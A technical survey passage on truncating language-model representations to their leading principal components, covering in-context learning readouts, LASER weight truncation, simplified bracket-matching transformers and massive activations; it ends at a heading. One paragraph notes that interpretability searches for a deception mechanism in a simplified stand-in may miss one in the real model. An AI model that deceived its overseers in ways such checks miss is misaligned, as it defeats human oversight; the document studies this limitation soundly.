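A prompt for SST-2, the film-review task, contains eight labeled reviews, called demonstrations, such as "I like this movie. Sentiment: positive". They are followed by a new review, called the query, and "Sentiment:". The model's answer is the token it predicts after the last colon. It counts as correct only if the right label scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

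Yang and colleagues collected the hidden state of that last colon for up to 1,000 queries per dataset and stacked them in a matrix, one for each layer. Each row therefore represents a different text, unlike the rows of a token matrix. They then applied a fixed projection that keeps the mean μ and the first r principal components (the columns of Vᵣ):

ĥ = μ + VᵣVᵣᵀ(h − μ).

The components come from the same queries on which they then measured accuracy, but the labels play no part in choosing them.

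The readout applies the model's unembedding matrix E, which has one row per token, directly to ĥ, so token v gets the score E_v · ĥ. The remaining layers never run, so the readout gives the model's own answer only at the last layer. A gain at layer 30 of 80 means that layer 30 has become easier to read directly, but the complete model might not answer any better.

Llama 2 70B averages 80.57% accuracy over six datasets with eight demonstrations and 0.24% with none. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so without demonstrations the model must mostly be producing words that aren't labels. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Donald Trump, label:" in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*. A model completes this with "President" when the intended answer is "Male".

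### Separability and alignment

Suppose there are two labels, A and B. For a direction u of length 1, the separability S(u) is the share of queries for which u · h ≥ 0 if the true label is A, and u · h < 0 if it is B. The maximum separability S* is the highest value of S(u) over all directions. Yang and colleagues prove that

accuracy ≤ S*.

The readout scores A at least as high as B when (E_A − E_B) · h ≥ 0. If A and B were the only tokens, accuracy would equal S(u), where u is the direction of E_A − E_B, and so couldn't exceed the maximum separability. Adding other tokens can only turn right answers into wrong ones. With more than two labels, the ceiling on accuracy is a weighted average of the maximum separabilities of all pairs of labels.

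Accuracy can fall short of the ceiling either because E_A − E_B points away from the direction that best separates the classes (poor directional alignment) or because some other token outscores both labels (poor output alignment).

Demonstrations mainly improve alignment. Yang and colleagues estimated separability by training a linear classifier on half of the hidden states and testing it on the other half. The estimates were close with and without demonstrations, even though accuracy differed by 80 points. So even without demonstrations, the hidden states distinguish positive from negative reviews, but the unembedding matrix doesn't map them to the right words.

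An ablation of induction heads supports this. At the final colon, these attention heads attend to the labels after earlier colons and copy them. Switching off the 10% of heads that do this most left separability largely intact but cut accuracy to 2.50%. Switching off the same number of random heads left accuracy at 79.13%.

Yang and colleagues also computed an effective dimension from the singular values σᵢ of the centred matrix,

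(Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴,

which equals k if k directions have equal variance and the rest have none. With demonstrations, it rises over the early layers and then falls as alignment improves. Without them, it only rises. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 lowered it steadily. The fall doesn't guarantee good alignment, though. When symbols such as @ and # replaced the labels in the demonstrations, the effective dimension still rose and fell, but alignment improved much less and accuracy dropped.

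### Results by dataset

The table shows how truncation affects the readout accuracy of Llama 2 70B. It gives the direction of each change but not the size, because Yang and colleagues plot the rank sweep and describe its results in words.

| Dataset | Labels | Ranks 1 and 2 | Rank 10, final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 2 | sometimes higher | higher |
| SUBJ (is a sentence subjective?) | 2 | sometimes higher | higher |
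| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2 | sometimes higher | no gain |
| SNLI (the same, with "maybe") | 3 | can fall in later layers | higher |
| CB (the same, with "maybe") | 3 | probably as for SNLI | no gain |
| TREC (what does a question ask for?) | 6 | lower at all layers | higher |

The appendix lists RTE as both a two-label and a three-label task. The three-label listing is probably a mistake for CB, because the RTE prompts offer only "true" and "false", while the CB prompts also offer "maybe". The entry for CB includes this correction.

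Yang and colleagues conclude that tasks with more labels need more dimensions. They report the loss on TREC at ranks 1 and 2 but not at rank 5, which fits the bound of K − 1 dimensions for a linear head with K labels. The bound doesn't strictly apply here, because the labels also compete with the rest of the vocabulary.

A model can still distinguish three or more labels at rank 1, because a linear readout can assign each label its own interval along a single direction. For example, "maybe" could occupy the interval between "false" and "true". TREC's labels, which include "human", "location" and "number", have no such natural order, which may be why rank 1 hurts performance more on TREC.

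At rank 10, the number of labels matters less than the kind of task. TREC, which has six labels, gains in the final layers, but RTE doesn't gain even though it has only two. Across the seven models, tasks that compare two texts benefited less than tasks with a single text. Yang and colleagues suggest that the combined meaning of two texts is harder to compress. With only six datasets, this effect is hard to separate from that of the number of labels.

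### How removing directions can raise accuracy

The largest gains, more than ten points at rank 10, came at layers where alignment was just beginning to improve. Yang and colleagues translated the top ten singular directions for SST-2 into tokens. At layer 20 none of the tokens were related to sentiment, but at layer 21 they included "negative". Most later layers kept the label-related directions and filtered out unrelated ones. On this account, truncation speeds up filtering that the model does anyway.

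Suppose, for example, that a layer represents each review with two numbers. The first is the score for "positive", and flipping its sign gives the score for "negative". The second is the score for "the".

| Review | Original state | Answer | State at rank 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | (3, 4) | "the" | (3, 2) | "positive" |
| positive | (3, 0) | "positive" | (3, 2) | "positive" |
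| negative | (−3, 4) | "the" | (−3, 2) | "negative" |
| negative | (−3, 0) | "negative" | (−3, 2) | "negative" |

The mean is (0, 2). The squared deviations from it sum to 36 along the first direction and 16 along the second, so rank-1 truncation keeps the first. The score for "the" becomes 2 for every review, which is never the highest score, and accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

The gain depends on the mean. If we add 2 to the second number of every review, the original states still give two right answers out of four. But after truncation "the" scores 4 every time, higher than both labels, so accuracy falls to zero. Truncation around the mean removes only what varies between queries, so it keeps a constant preference for an irrelevant word.

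Truncation also can't make classes easier to separate with a flat boundary. For any vector w,

w · ĥ = (VᵣVᵣᵀw) · h + constant,

so every flat boundary between truncated states corresponds to one between the original states that makes the same decisions. Apart from differences in where the boundary may lie, a gain must come from better alignment. Some of it may be directional. At rank 1, the choice between two labels depends on h only through v₁ · h, where v₁ is the first principal component, even if E_A − E_B points mostly elsewhere. If v₁ separates the classes well, truncation corrects the direction of the decision, though the threshold may still be wrong. Comparing only the label scores, before and after truncation, would show how much of the gain comes from this and how much from eliminating other words.

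Cho and colleagues tested a related idea with the later layers still running. They inserted a trainable map of rank r into Llama 3.2 1B, at the last token of prompts without demonstrations:

h → hW_enc W_dec.

Here W_enc reduces the 2,048 numbers to r, and W_dec expands them again. A rank of 2 was enough to raise accuracy on SST-2 significantly above the 4.49% the model scores on its own. Cho and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of information irrelevant to the task.

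Removal is probably only part of the explanation, because W_dec can also write new directions into the hidden state. When the researchers changed the required answers to "A" and "B", retraining W_dec alone gave 84% accuracy, while retraining W_enc alone gave 0%. So the map also learns which words to produce. Yang and colleagues used a projection with no trained part, which makes their gains better evidence that removal itself can help.

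The method also failed on a task where each input has a different answer. No tested rank improved the prediction of countries' capitals, though a low-rank map did improve the prediction of famous people's professions. Cho and colleagues point out that a capital identifies its country, so the model can't discard the information that distinguishes one country from another. It can discard much of the information that distinguishes one person from another, because many people share a profession.

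### LASER and truncated weights

Gains of this kind first attracted attention in work on weights. In 2023, *The Truth Is in There*, by Sharma, Ash and Misra, introduced LASER, or layer-selective rank reduction. It replaces a single weight matrix with its truncated SVD, without further training or changes to the rest of the model. A search determines which matrix to replace and at what rank. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the standard search covers two feed-forward matrices per layer and seven ranks, or 392 versions. Sharma and colleagues chose the best version on 20% of each dataset and tested it on the other 80%. The table gives some of their results in percent.

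| Task | GPT-J | GPT-J with LASER | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B with LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (recall facts) | 13.1 | 24.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| HotPotQA (answer harder questions) | 19.6 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| FEVER (is a claim true?) | 50.2 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 64.5 |
| Bios Gender (infer gender from a biography) | 70.9 | 97.5 | 75.5 | 88.4 |

The best truncation for GPT-J on CounterFact kept only 1% of the maximum rank of a matrix in the last layer. The gains came mostly from truncating late feed-forward layers, while truncating early ones hurt performance. On CounterFact, the gains were largest for facts that rarely appear in the training data.

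Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-J with only the discarded components in the matrix to find out what those components did. The model then produced common words or wrong answers of the right kind. For "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of", the kept components gave "Dutch", the discarded ones gave "French", and the full matrix gave "the". They hypothesise that conflicting answers cancel out and leave a generic word.

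Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offer a simpler explanation, that feed-forward layers learn which words commonly follow others, such as "the" after "in". After "Madrid is located in", LASER lowered the probability of "the" in Pythia-1B from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. But "the" was hardly a mistake, since the full model continued with "the north of Spain". When the prompt was changed to "Madrid is located in the country of", the model produced "Spain" without truncation.

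Better prompts can remove LASER's benefit on harder tasks too. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, LASER raised the accuracy of the language model Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% with one worked example in the prompt. With the standard eight examples, LASER lowered accuracy slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%. In the follow-up *Compress to Impress*, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), who include one of LASER's authors, similarly attribute such gains largely to adaptation to a task's prompt and answer format. They found that 100 examples were enough to choose which matrices to truncate.

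Generic words can't explain every gain. For Bios Gender, Sharma and colleagues compared only the probabilities of "male" and "female", so "the" could not be chosen, yet GPT-J's accuracy still rose by 26.6 points. Its average loss on the correct word also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20, so LASER made the correct label outrank the wrong one more often without making it more probable overall. The original model may have favoured one label, and truncation may have reduced that bias. Accuracies for each gender would help to test this.

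Small singular values can also carry information a model needs. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of one type in Pythia. In some feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. In BERT, removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning on a question-answering task hardly affected the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning relies on these small values, and that this reconciles LASER's gains with reports of damage. But a model cut before fine-tuning can also compensate for the cut as it trains. Further training of the model cut after fine-tuning would separate the two explanations.

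### Gains and what a model needs

Removing directions that have no effect on the output would leave every answer unchanged. A gain in accuracy after truncation, whether at the last layer or in the complete model under LASER, is therefore evidence that the model was using the discarded directions, just as a loss would be.

The same components can hinder a model in one task and help it in another. Truncating GPT-J's feed-forward input matrices raised its perplexity on ordinary text from 4.8 to 5.0, making it slightly worse at the task it was trained for. A preference for "the" lowers accuracy when only "positive" and "negative" count as answers, but it helps a model write English. A claim about what the model needs must therefore specify a task and a rule for scoring the answers.

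A rank sweep usually accepts any rank at which accuracy falls by no more than some tolerance, so it treats every gain in accuracy as a success. One can count how often the truncated and original models give the same answer to find out how much of the original computation survives. In the example with four reviews, accuracy doubles at rank 1, but half of the answers change.

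## Truncated models that match the original only on familiar inputs

Counting how often a truncated model and the original give the same answer is a stricter test than comparing their accuracies, but the result depends on the inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, limited part of a small transformer to four dimensions. On one set of test inputs, the truncated model's predictions almost always matched the full model's. On another set, the predictions differed considerably, although the full model was still almost always right.

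### Matching brackets

The transformers learned to predict the next symbol in strings of balanced brackets, such as "( [ ] { } )", with 20 types of bracket. The depth at any point in a string is the number of brackets still open, and it never exceeded ten in the training strings. A closing bracket has to match the most recent open bracket, which may be far back in the string. Friedman and colleagues tested the models on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right type of closing bracket the highest probability.

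A string's structure is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, whatever their types, so "( [ ] )" and "{ }" have the same structure. After training on 200,000 strings, the models faced three kinds of test:

- Seen structures: the structure occurred in training, but with other types of bracket. These strings have at most 30 symbols.
- Unseen structures: the structure never occurred in training. One set has strings of up to 32 symbols and another has longer ones.
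- Greater depth: the brackets go up to 20 deep.

The original models reached perfect accuracy on familiar material, nearly perfect accuracy on unseen structures, and about 75% accuracy at greater depth.

### Keys, queries and depth

An attention head multiplies each token's hidden state by two learned matrices to get a query q and a key k. Seen from token i, token j then gets a weight proportional to

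exp(qᵢ · kⱼ).

The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. Keys and queries therefore determine which tokens the head uses, and values determine what information it gets from them.

Two layers with one head each are enough to match brackets. Friedman and colleagues describe an algorithm that other researchers had written by hand:

1. The first head gives all tokens so far the same weight, and counts each opening bracket as 1 and each closing bracket as −1. At position t, the average is the depth divided by t.
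2. The first layer's feed-forward part turns this number into a vector that identifies the depth.
3. The second head uses these vectors as keys and queries. It puts its weight on the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, and that bracket's type gives the answer.

For "( [ ]", the depths are 1, 2 and 1. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is "(", so the next closing bracket has to be ")".

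The trained models resembled this algorithm. In the second layer, the direction of a key or query reflected depth, and its length reflected position. One of the leading singular directions separated odd depths from even ones.

Each key and query has 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's keys and queries for 1,000 training strings, computed the SVD of the whole collection, and projected every key and query onto the first r singular vectors. The product qᵢ · kⱼ then becomes

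qᵢ · VᵣVᵣᵀkⱼ,

where the columns of Vᵣ are those vectors. This is a fixed projection, but a narrower one than truncating the whole hidden state. It leaves the values alone, so the four dimensions only have to locate the right bracket and don't have to identify its type.

### Seen and unseen structures

At rank 4, the truncated model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of the seen structures, but it did much worse than the original on unseen ones. Another simplification, which replaced each key and query with the nearest of a few typical ones, produced the same kind of gap.

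The truncated model diverges from the original even on ordinary new strings from the training distribution. Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from that distribution, and the results were nearly identical to those on the long unseen structures. Almost all of the fresh strings had unseen structures too, because the number of possible structures grows so fast, from 42 for five pairs of brackets to 16,796 for ten and billions for twenty. New strings with seen structures are unusual, since a structure is only likely to recur if it is short.

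The gap also appeared on strings of up to 32 symbols with unseen structures, so length does not fully explain it. But even these strings are probably more complicated than the ones whose structures recur.

A small example shows how truncation could be harmless only on simple strings. Suppose each key has two numbers. The first is 3 for even depths and −3 for odd ones, and the second distinguishes depths 1 and 2 from depths 3 and 4. The current depth is 2, so the query is (3, 1).

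| Depth of opening bracket | Key | Score | Score at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, 1) | −8 | −9 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | (−3, −1) | −10 | −9 |
| 4 | (3, −1) | 8 | 9 |

The full model gives the bracket at depth 2 about 88% of the weight and the one at depth 4 about 12%. Rank-1 truncation keeps only the first number in each hidden representation, so the two brackets get equal weight. But in a string that never goes deeper than 3, the correct bracket is the only one at an even depth, so truncation causes no error.

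The errors in the real models are consistent with this explanation. On the shorter unseen structures, the truncated head generally put its highest weight an even number of positions before the correct one. After t symbols, the numbers of opening and closing brackets add up to t and differ by the depth, so depth and position are always both odd or both even. An error of an even number of positions therefore means that the head still distinguishes odd from even depths but has lost some of the finer distinctions.

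### Errors at greater depth

Friedman and colleagues tested a rank-8 version of the model on deeper strings. Its errors resembled the original's overall, but it did poorly at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, where the original still generalised.

They also checked which bracket got the highest weight when the original model's prediction was wrong. At shallower depths, both the original and the rank-8 model tended to choose brackets two levels too deep or too shallow. Beyond depth 10, their choices diverged. In another training run, the rank-8 model was more likely to choose brackets four levels too shallow once the depth exceeded 15. A researcher who studied only the rank-8 model could therefore explain some of the original model's mistakes within the training range, but would be wrong about the original's behavior outside that range.

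A third simplification, called one-hot attention, used no data. It gave all of the second head's attention to the highest-scoring token. This hardly changed the predictions except at greater depth, where the simplified model did slightly better than the original.

The original model sometimes gives the right bracket the highest weight but spreads too much weight over the others. If one "(" has a weight of 0.4 and three "[" have 0.2 each, the model chooses "[" because its weights total 0.6. One-hot attention would choose "(" because it has the highest individual weight. Like the truncations that raised Llama 2's accuracy, this simplification improves on the original and so makes the original look better than it is.

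### Code in other programming languages

Friedman and colleagues ran a similar test on larger models that predict computer code one character at a time. These models have four layers, four heads per layer, and keys and queries of 64 numbers each. They were trained on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The researchers truncated one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same on characters the original model got right.

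At every rank tested, the truncated models agreed with the originals more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Deeper bracket nesting in Java had no discernible effect on agreement. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code often reveals which bracket comes next, so a model can predict it without matching brackets precisely.

The gap was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. For these repeated names, truncating one head to rank 16 reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on other languages. This head appears to be an induction head, the type that copies labels from the demonstrations in Llama 2's prompts. To copy a name, the model has to find one exact place in the text, whereas it can predict a space from many local cues.

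New inputs don't always cause a gap between the truncated model and the original. Friedman and colleagues also trained models to translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. In training, the word "jump" appeared only on its own, while the test combined it with other words. The original model was about 99% accurate on this test, and truncation did no more damage than on familiar instructions. An earlier study found that models which pass this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted to the training data would work for "jump" too. On sequences longer than any in training, the gap was small but consistent. New inputs seem to cause a gap only when the model handles them with directions that truncation removes.

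### Easy and hard features

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied why a model would put something it needs into directions with little variance. They used networks whose correct computation they knew in advance. Lampinen also worked on the bracket study.

Their simplest network takes a list of zeros and ones and outputs two features of it. The easy feature is a copy of one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The two features are statistically independent, and the trained network computes both perfectly on new data. Yet the easy feature explains far more of the variance in the 64 numbers of the last layer before the outputs than the hard one does.

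With only the first two principal components, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance and stayed there until at least four components were available. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the leading components instead, its accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

Two directions would have been enough, since each binary output depends on only one direction, but the first two components did not include the direction for the hard feature.

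The variance that a feature contributes depends on how far it moves the hidden state. Suppose a feature is present in a share p of the inputs and shifts the hidden state by a distance δ when present. If it is independent of everything else, it adds

p(1 − p)δ²

to the total variance. With p = 0.5, a feature with δ = 4 adds 4 and one with δ = 1 adds only 0.25. The output layer can make up for the smaller shift with a weight four times as large, and then the two features have equally strong effects on their outputs. Variance leaves out that weight.

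Interventions on the trained network support this. Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted the average difference between hidden states with and without a feature. They could reverse the network's answer for either feature without changing the other answer, so the network uses both directions. Reversing the answer for the hard feature took a much smaller change to the hidden states.

### Why easy features get more variance

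The order of learning partly explains why the easy feature accounts for more variance than the hard one. The network learns the easy feature almost immediately, and a linear probe can recover it with at least 98% accuracy even before training. The variance explained by the easy feature keeps growing after that, especially while the network is learning the hard feature. To separate order from difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

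A network can also compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Each method produces different intermediate results, which add their own variance. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs. The gap disappeared if the network had learned the hard feature first, but a large gap remained if it had learned both features together. Accounting for the difference therefore required changing both the training order and the measurement.

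Features present in 10% of the training inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network computed all of them perfectly. The formula above predicts some of this difference, since p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the rare features and 0.25 for the common ones. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that a network learns common features earlier because they affect more of its weight updates.

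When components are ordered by variance, the hard feature appears later as the number of easy features grows. In plots of the leading components, it appeared in the third component with one easy feature and in the sixth with four. A language model represents a great many features, so a hard one could appear very late in this order.

These tendencies have exceptions. When Lampinen and colleagues combined dropout with the Adam optimiser, the fully trained network slightly favoured the hard feature at moderate dropout rates. Image networks with skip connections learned colour before shape, but shape accounted for more of the variance, at least for images of a single object. Assuming that the easy features come first is therefore not enough to correct a PCA.

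### Applying this to the bracket models

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that more challenging test inputs may depend on complex features with little variance, which truncation removes first. In the bracket models, the easy feature would be the depth's parity (whether it is odd or even), because it matches the parity of the position, which the model receives directly. The exact depth requires counting. A short string may need only the parity, while a long one with many levels needs the exact depth. In the network with two outputs, however, parity is the hard feature, because it depends on four separate inputs.

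Depth as a whole is not a weak feature, however. When Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to classify bracket strings, maximum depth explained more variance in the encoder (the part that reads the string) than any other feature they measured. The explanation therefore works only if the fine distinctions between depths are weak.

Friedman and colleagues also consider the simpler possibility that the strings used to find the singular vectors contained too few examples of what the new strings require. This is plausible beyond depth ten, since the training strings never go that deep and their leading directions separate the deeper levels poorly. It is a poor explanation for the results on fresh strings from the training distribution, because the singular vectors came from that same distribution, and low variance fits those results better.

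If the fitting data caused the mismatch, adding deep strings to the 1,000 should restore agreement at the same rank. If the mismatch arose because the necessary directions have little variance, fixing it would require a higher rank or a different way of choosing directions.

### Rank and the test distribution

The smallest rank that meets a given tolerance can change with the test inputs, even for the same model. In the bracket models, four dimensions are enough for seen structures but not for unseen ones. A statement such as "this head uses four dimensions" is therefore incomplete without a description of the test inputs.

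An average over one test set can also hide poor agreement on a small group of difficult inputs. Suppose 95% of the inputs are easy and the truncated model agrees with the original on all of them, but on only 40% of the rest. Overall agreement is then 97%, which is within a tolerance of five points. Reporting agreement separately for rare or difficult inputs would show the gap.

One can reply that a claim about a single distribution is often enough. A company that uses a classifier only for film reviews has little reason to care how a truncated version handles legal contracts. Research on compression supports this. *Swift-SVD* (2026) compressed language models with low-rank approximations fitted to different texts and tested them on seven common-sense tasks. Fitting to each task's own data gave notably higher accuracy than fitting to general web text. Fitting to a mixture of data from all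 the tasks did almost as well as fitting to each separately, so modest variety in the data can widen the range of inputs for which the approximation works.

Results can be stable within one dataset, but that stability is not evidence about other datasets. In *SVD-LLM V2* (2025), which removed 20% of the parameters of LLaMA-7B, changing the number of fitting texts or drawing a different sample from the same dataset changed perplexity by no more than 1%. The bracket results were consistent over three training runs, but the truncated models still diverged from the originals on unseen structures.

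Lampinen and colleagues similarly defend analyses based on variance, arguing that high-variance features do play an important part in the computation, so the bias limits the conclusions without making them worthless. This defence supports claims about what a model uses, but not the claims that it uses nothing else, which some applications depend on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes researchers who look for a mechanism of deception in a simplified stand-in for a model and find none. They can conclude only that the stand-in has no such mechanism, which is a weak guarantee about the original. Inputs that lead a model to deceive may also be rare in the data used to build the stand-in.

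### Larger models

The bracket and code models are tiny, which Friedman and colleagues list as a limitation. Nobody seems to have repeated their comparison over a range of ranks on a large language model, but several studies have tested parts of it on larger models.

The results for attention keys are fairly reassuring. *Loki* (Singhania, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examined 11 models, the largest with at least 70 billion parameters. Explaining 90% of the variance took about 80 of a key's 128 dimensions, and the number for each layer was consistent across three English datasets. The method finds principal components on Wikipedia text and uses the top 25% to 50% of them to estimate which earlier tokens matter most. In one setting, this lowered accuracy by an average of 6.8% over six benchmarks and eight models. However, the method uses the truncated keys only to select tokens. The model then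 computes its attention to those tokens with the full keys, so this test is much milder than the one on the bracket models.

*KV-CoRE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effective rank of keys as a share of the maximum. In Qwen3-4B, this share ranged only from 0.421 to 0.432 across five English datasets, which included medical questions and code. For questions in 14 other languages, it ranged from 0.337 for Arabic to 0.383 for Czech and German. Llama 2 7B varied much more, from 0.023 to 0.265 on the English datasets. The low values for Arabic and a few other languages may reflect limited training data, so less familiar text does not necessarily have a higher rank.

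Hidden representations of two datasets can also have the same rank but vary along different directions. Testing whether the directions carry over requires fitting them on one dataset and applying them to another.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, come closest to doing this. They studied sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which approximate a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Let Π be the projection onto the r strongest directions of the hidden states for familiar text, and Π′ the projection onto the r strongest for new text. Lim and colleagues measure the distance between the two subspaces by

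Δ = ‖Π′ − Π‖,

the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Π′ − Π. They prove that using the old directions on new text causes an additional squared error of at least γΔ²/2, where γ is the difference between the r-th and (r + 1)-th eigenvalues for the new text.

The formula is exact in two dimensions. Suppose the new hidden states have an average squared length of 10, with 9 along their strongest direction and 1 perpendicular to it. Keeping only the strongest direction loses 1. Keeping only a direction rotated by 30 degrees from it gives Δ² = 2 sin² 30° = 0.5. Since γ = 8, the additional error is 8 × 0.5/2 = 2, and the total loss rises from 1 to 3.

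Lim and colleagues then adapted the dictionaries to new text without retraining them. They rotated the dictionaries' main directions towards those of the new text and refitted the result. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss changed on prompts designed to induce false statements when a sparse autoencoder's approximation replaced the actual hidden states.

| Model | Original dictionary | Adapted dictionary | Reduction |
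|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.0406 | 0.0017 | 96% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0252 | 0.0163 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0652 | 0.0602 | 8% |

Dictionaries fitted to familiar text miss something on new text in all three models, but adapting them recovers very little in the largest. The directions may shift less in larger models, or 64 adapted directions may be too few for Llama's 4,096-dimensional hidden states. Three models, with autoencoders from different sources, are also too few to establish a trend with size.

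Aligning the subspaces alone was not enough either. In GPT-2, rotating the dictionary of a related tool reduced Δ from 7.63 to 0, but a measure of how strongly the dictionary's main features affect the model's output fell from 0.74 to 0.44. With the refitting step, Δ was 1.59 and the measure rose to 0.96. The bound applies only to squared error, not to this measure.

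## Language models that keep the variance and lose the predictions

Language models usually predict ordinary text poorly when their activations are reduced to a handful of principal components, even if those components hold almost all of the variance. When Salfati projected GPT-2's activations onto 8 of their 768 principal components, about 95% of the variance survived but the predictions became nearly useless. A few huge activations inflate such percentages, and variance doesn't measure how strongly the output responds to each direction. Fine-tuned classifiers can often work with so few components because choosing between a few labels takes many fewer directions than predicting words.

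### GPT-2 on its leading components

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives the i-th of N tokens the probability pᵢ, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. The last column of the table shows Salfati's perplexities converted to the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean).

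| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 0.03% |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 0.2% |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 0.7% |
| 768 | 100% | 47 | 2.1% |

Even with a third of the components and 99.9% of the variance, perplexity triples.

The study is small. Salfati measured activations on 8,192 tokens of Wikipedia text and computed perplexity on 16 held-out samples, but recommends at least 1,000 for practical use. The rise in perplexity from 47 to 3,441 is too large to be chance, but the exact values are uncertain. Salfati is the only author and works at a compression company, fraQtl AI Research. A companion paper argues for storing activations at lower precision instead of reducing their rank, so a bad result for rank reduction supports its argument.

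The projection also covers blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2's 12 blocks, so the table doesn't show how many components a single layer needs. Errors add up from block to block, and each changed block gives the next one unfamiliar inputs. In another of Salfati's experiments, replacing five blocks in sequence with linear approximations raised perplexity by 151, while replacing only the last block of Mistral 7B raised it by 1.71.

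Salfati's explanation is that a direction's importance is its variance times its sensitivity, where sensitivity is how much the output changes for a small change along the direction. PCA ranks directions by variance alone. To measure sensitivity, Salfati added noise along each principal component, with a standard deviation of 1% of the hidden state's length. Averaged over tokens, sensitivity was roughly the same for all 768 components.

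This measurement doesn't fit the explanation. If every direction has the same sensitivity, importance is proportional to variance, and PCA ranks the directions correctly. But Salfati concludes that importance is spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard. The perplexities could still be consistent with equal sensitivity if losing 5% of the variance is enough to harm the predictions this much.

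A comparison on Mistral 7B offers some independent support. Salfati found that the 128 directions at block 15 that correlate best with the last block's hidden states overlap by only 4% with the top 128 principal components. Two random sets of 128 directions in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 128/4,096, or 3%, if overlap means the average share of squared length they have in common. So variance is a very poor guide to which directions correlate with later hidden states. However, the method rescales all directions to equal variance before comparing them, and predicting a later hidden state isn't the same as predicting the next token.

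### A few huge activations

Massive activations are unusually large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' hidden states, often those of the first token. They are connected with attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever the text is about. An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still assign weight to some token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traced how massive activations form in Qwen3-4B. Before layer 7, the model amplifies the first token about as much as the others. A single layer then makes it far larger, and skip connections preserve the difference through the following layers.

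One such token per text can dominate a PCA. Suppose every text has 100 tokens, and the first token has the value 100 along some direction while all the others have 0. The variance along this direction is

0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99.

If the variance in all other directions adds up to 1, the first principal component accounts for 99% of the total. Its value only separates the first token in a text from the rest. Truncating to rank 1 would keep that 99% but lose every difference among the other 99 tokens.

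In a real language model, one direction can hold nearly all the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the first principal component of Pythia-1.4B holds 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% at the last layer. The same model can therefore look almost one-dimensional or not, depending on the layer. Normalisation, which rescales each token's vector by its size, can also greatly reduce the first component's share, because a token whose vector was a hundred times longer than the others then no longer counts for more.

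Leaving out the first token sometimes has a similar effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowers the first component's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

There is a simple correction. If the first component holds a share w₁ of the variance and the approximation reproduces it almost exactly, then

share of the other variance lost ≈ share of all variance lost / (1 − w₁).

For Qwen-2.5-7B, a sparse autoencoder explained 99.96% of the overall variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. For an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, the share of variance missed outside the first component was 10.9 times the share missed overall in the original hidden states, but only 1.03 times in the normalised ones.

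Salfati's table looks different after a correction of this kind. Two components hold 90% of GPT-2's variance after block 3, so at most 10% lies outside them. Keeping eight components loses 5% of the total variance, which is at least half of that remainder. If other blocks are similar, the collapse in predictions is unsurprising. But keeping 256 components loses only 0.1% of the total, which may be as little as 1% of the remainder, and perplexity still triples. This may be because errors accumulate over six blocks, or because the lost directions matter more than their variance suggests.

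A model may well need the first component, even though it is only one direction, however much variance it holds. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites earlier work in which removing single weights that produce massive activations severely damaged a model. The paper's own method sets the first component aside while training the autoencoder, then puts it back so that the attention sinks keep working.

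### Which directions SliceGPT deletes

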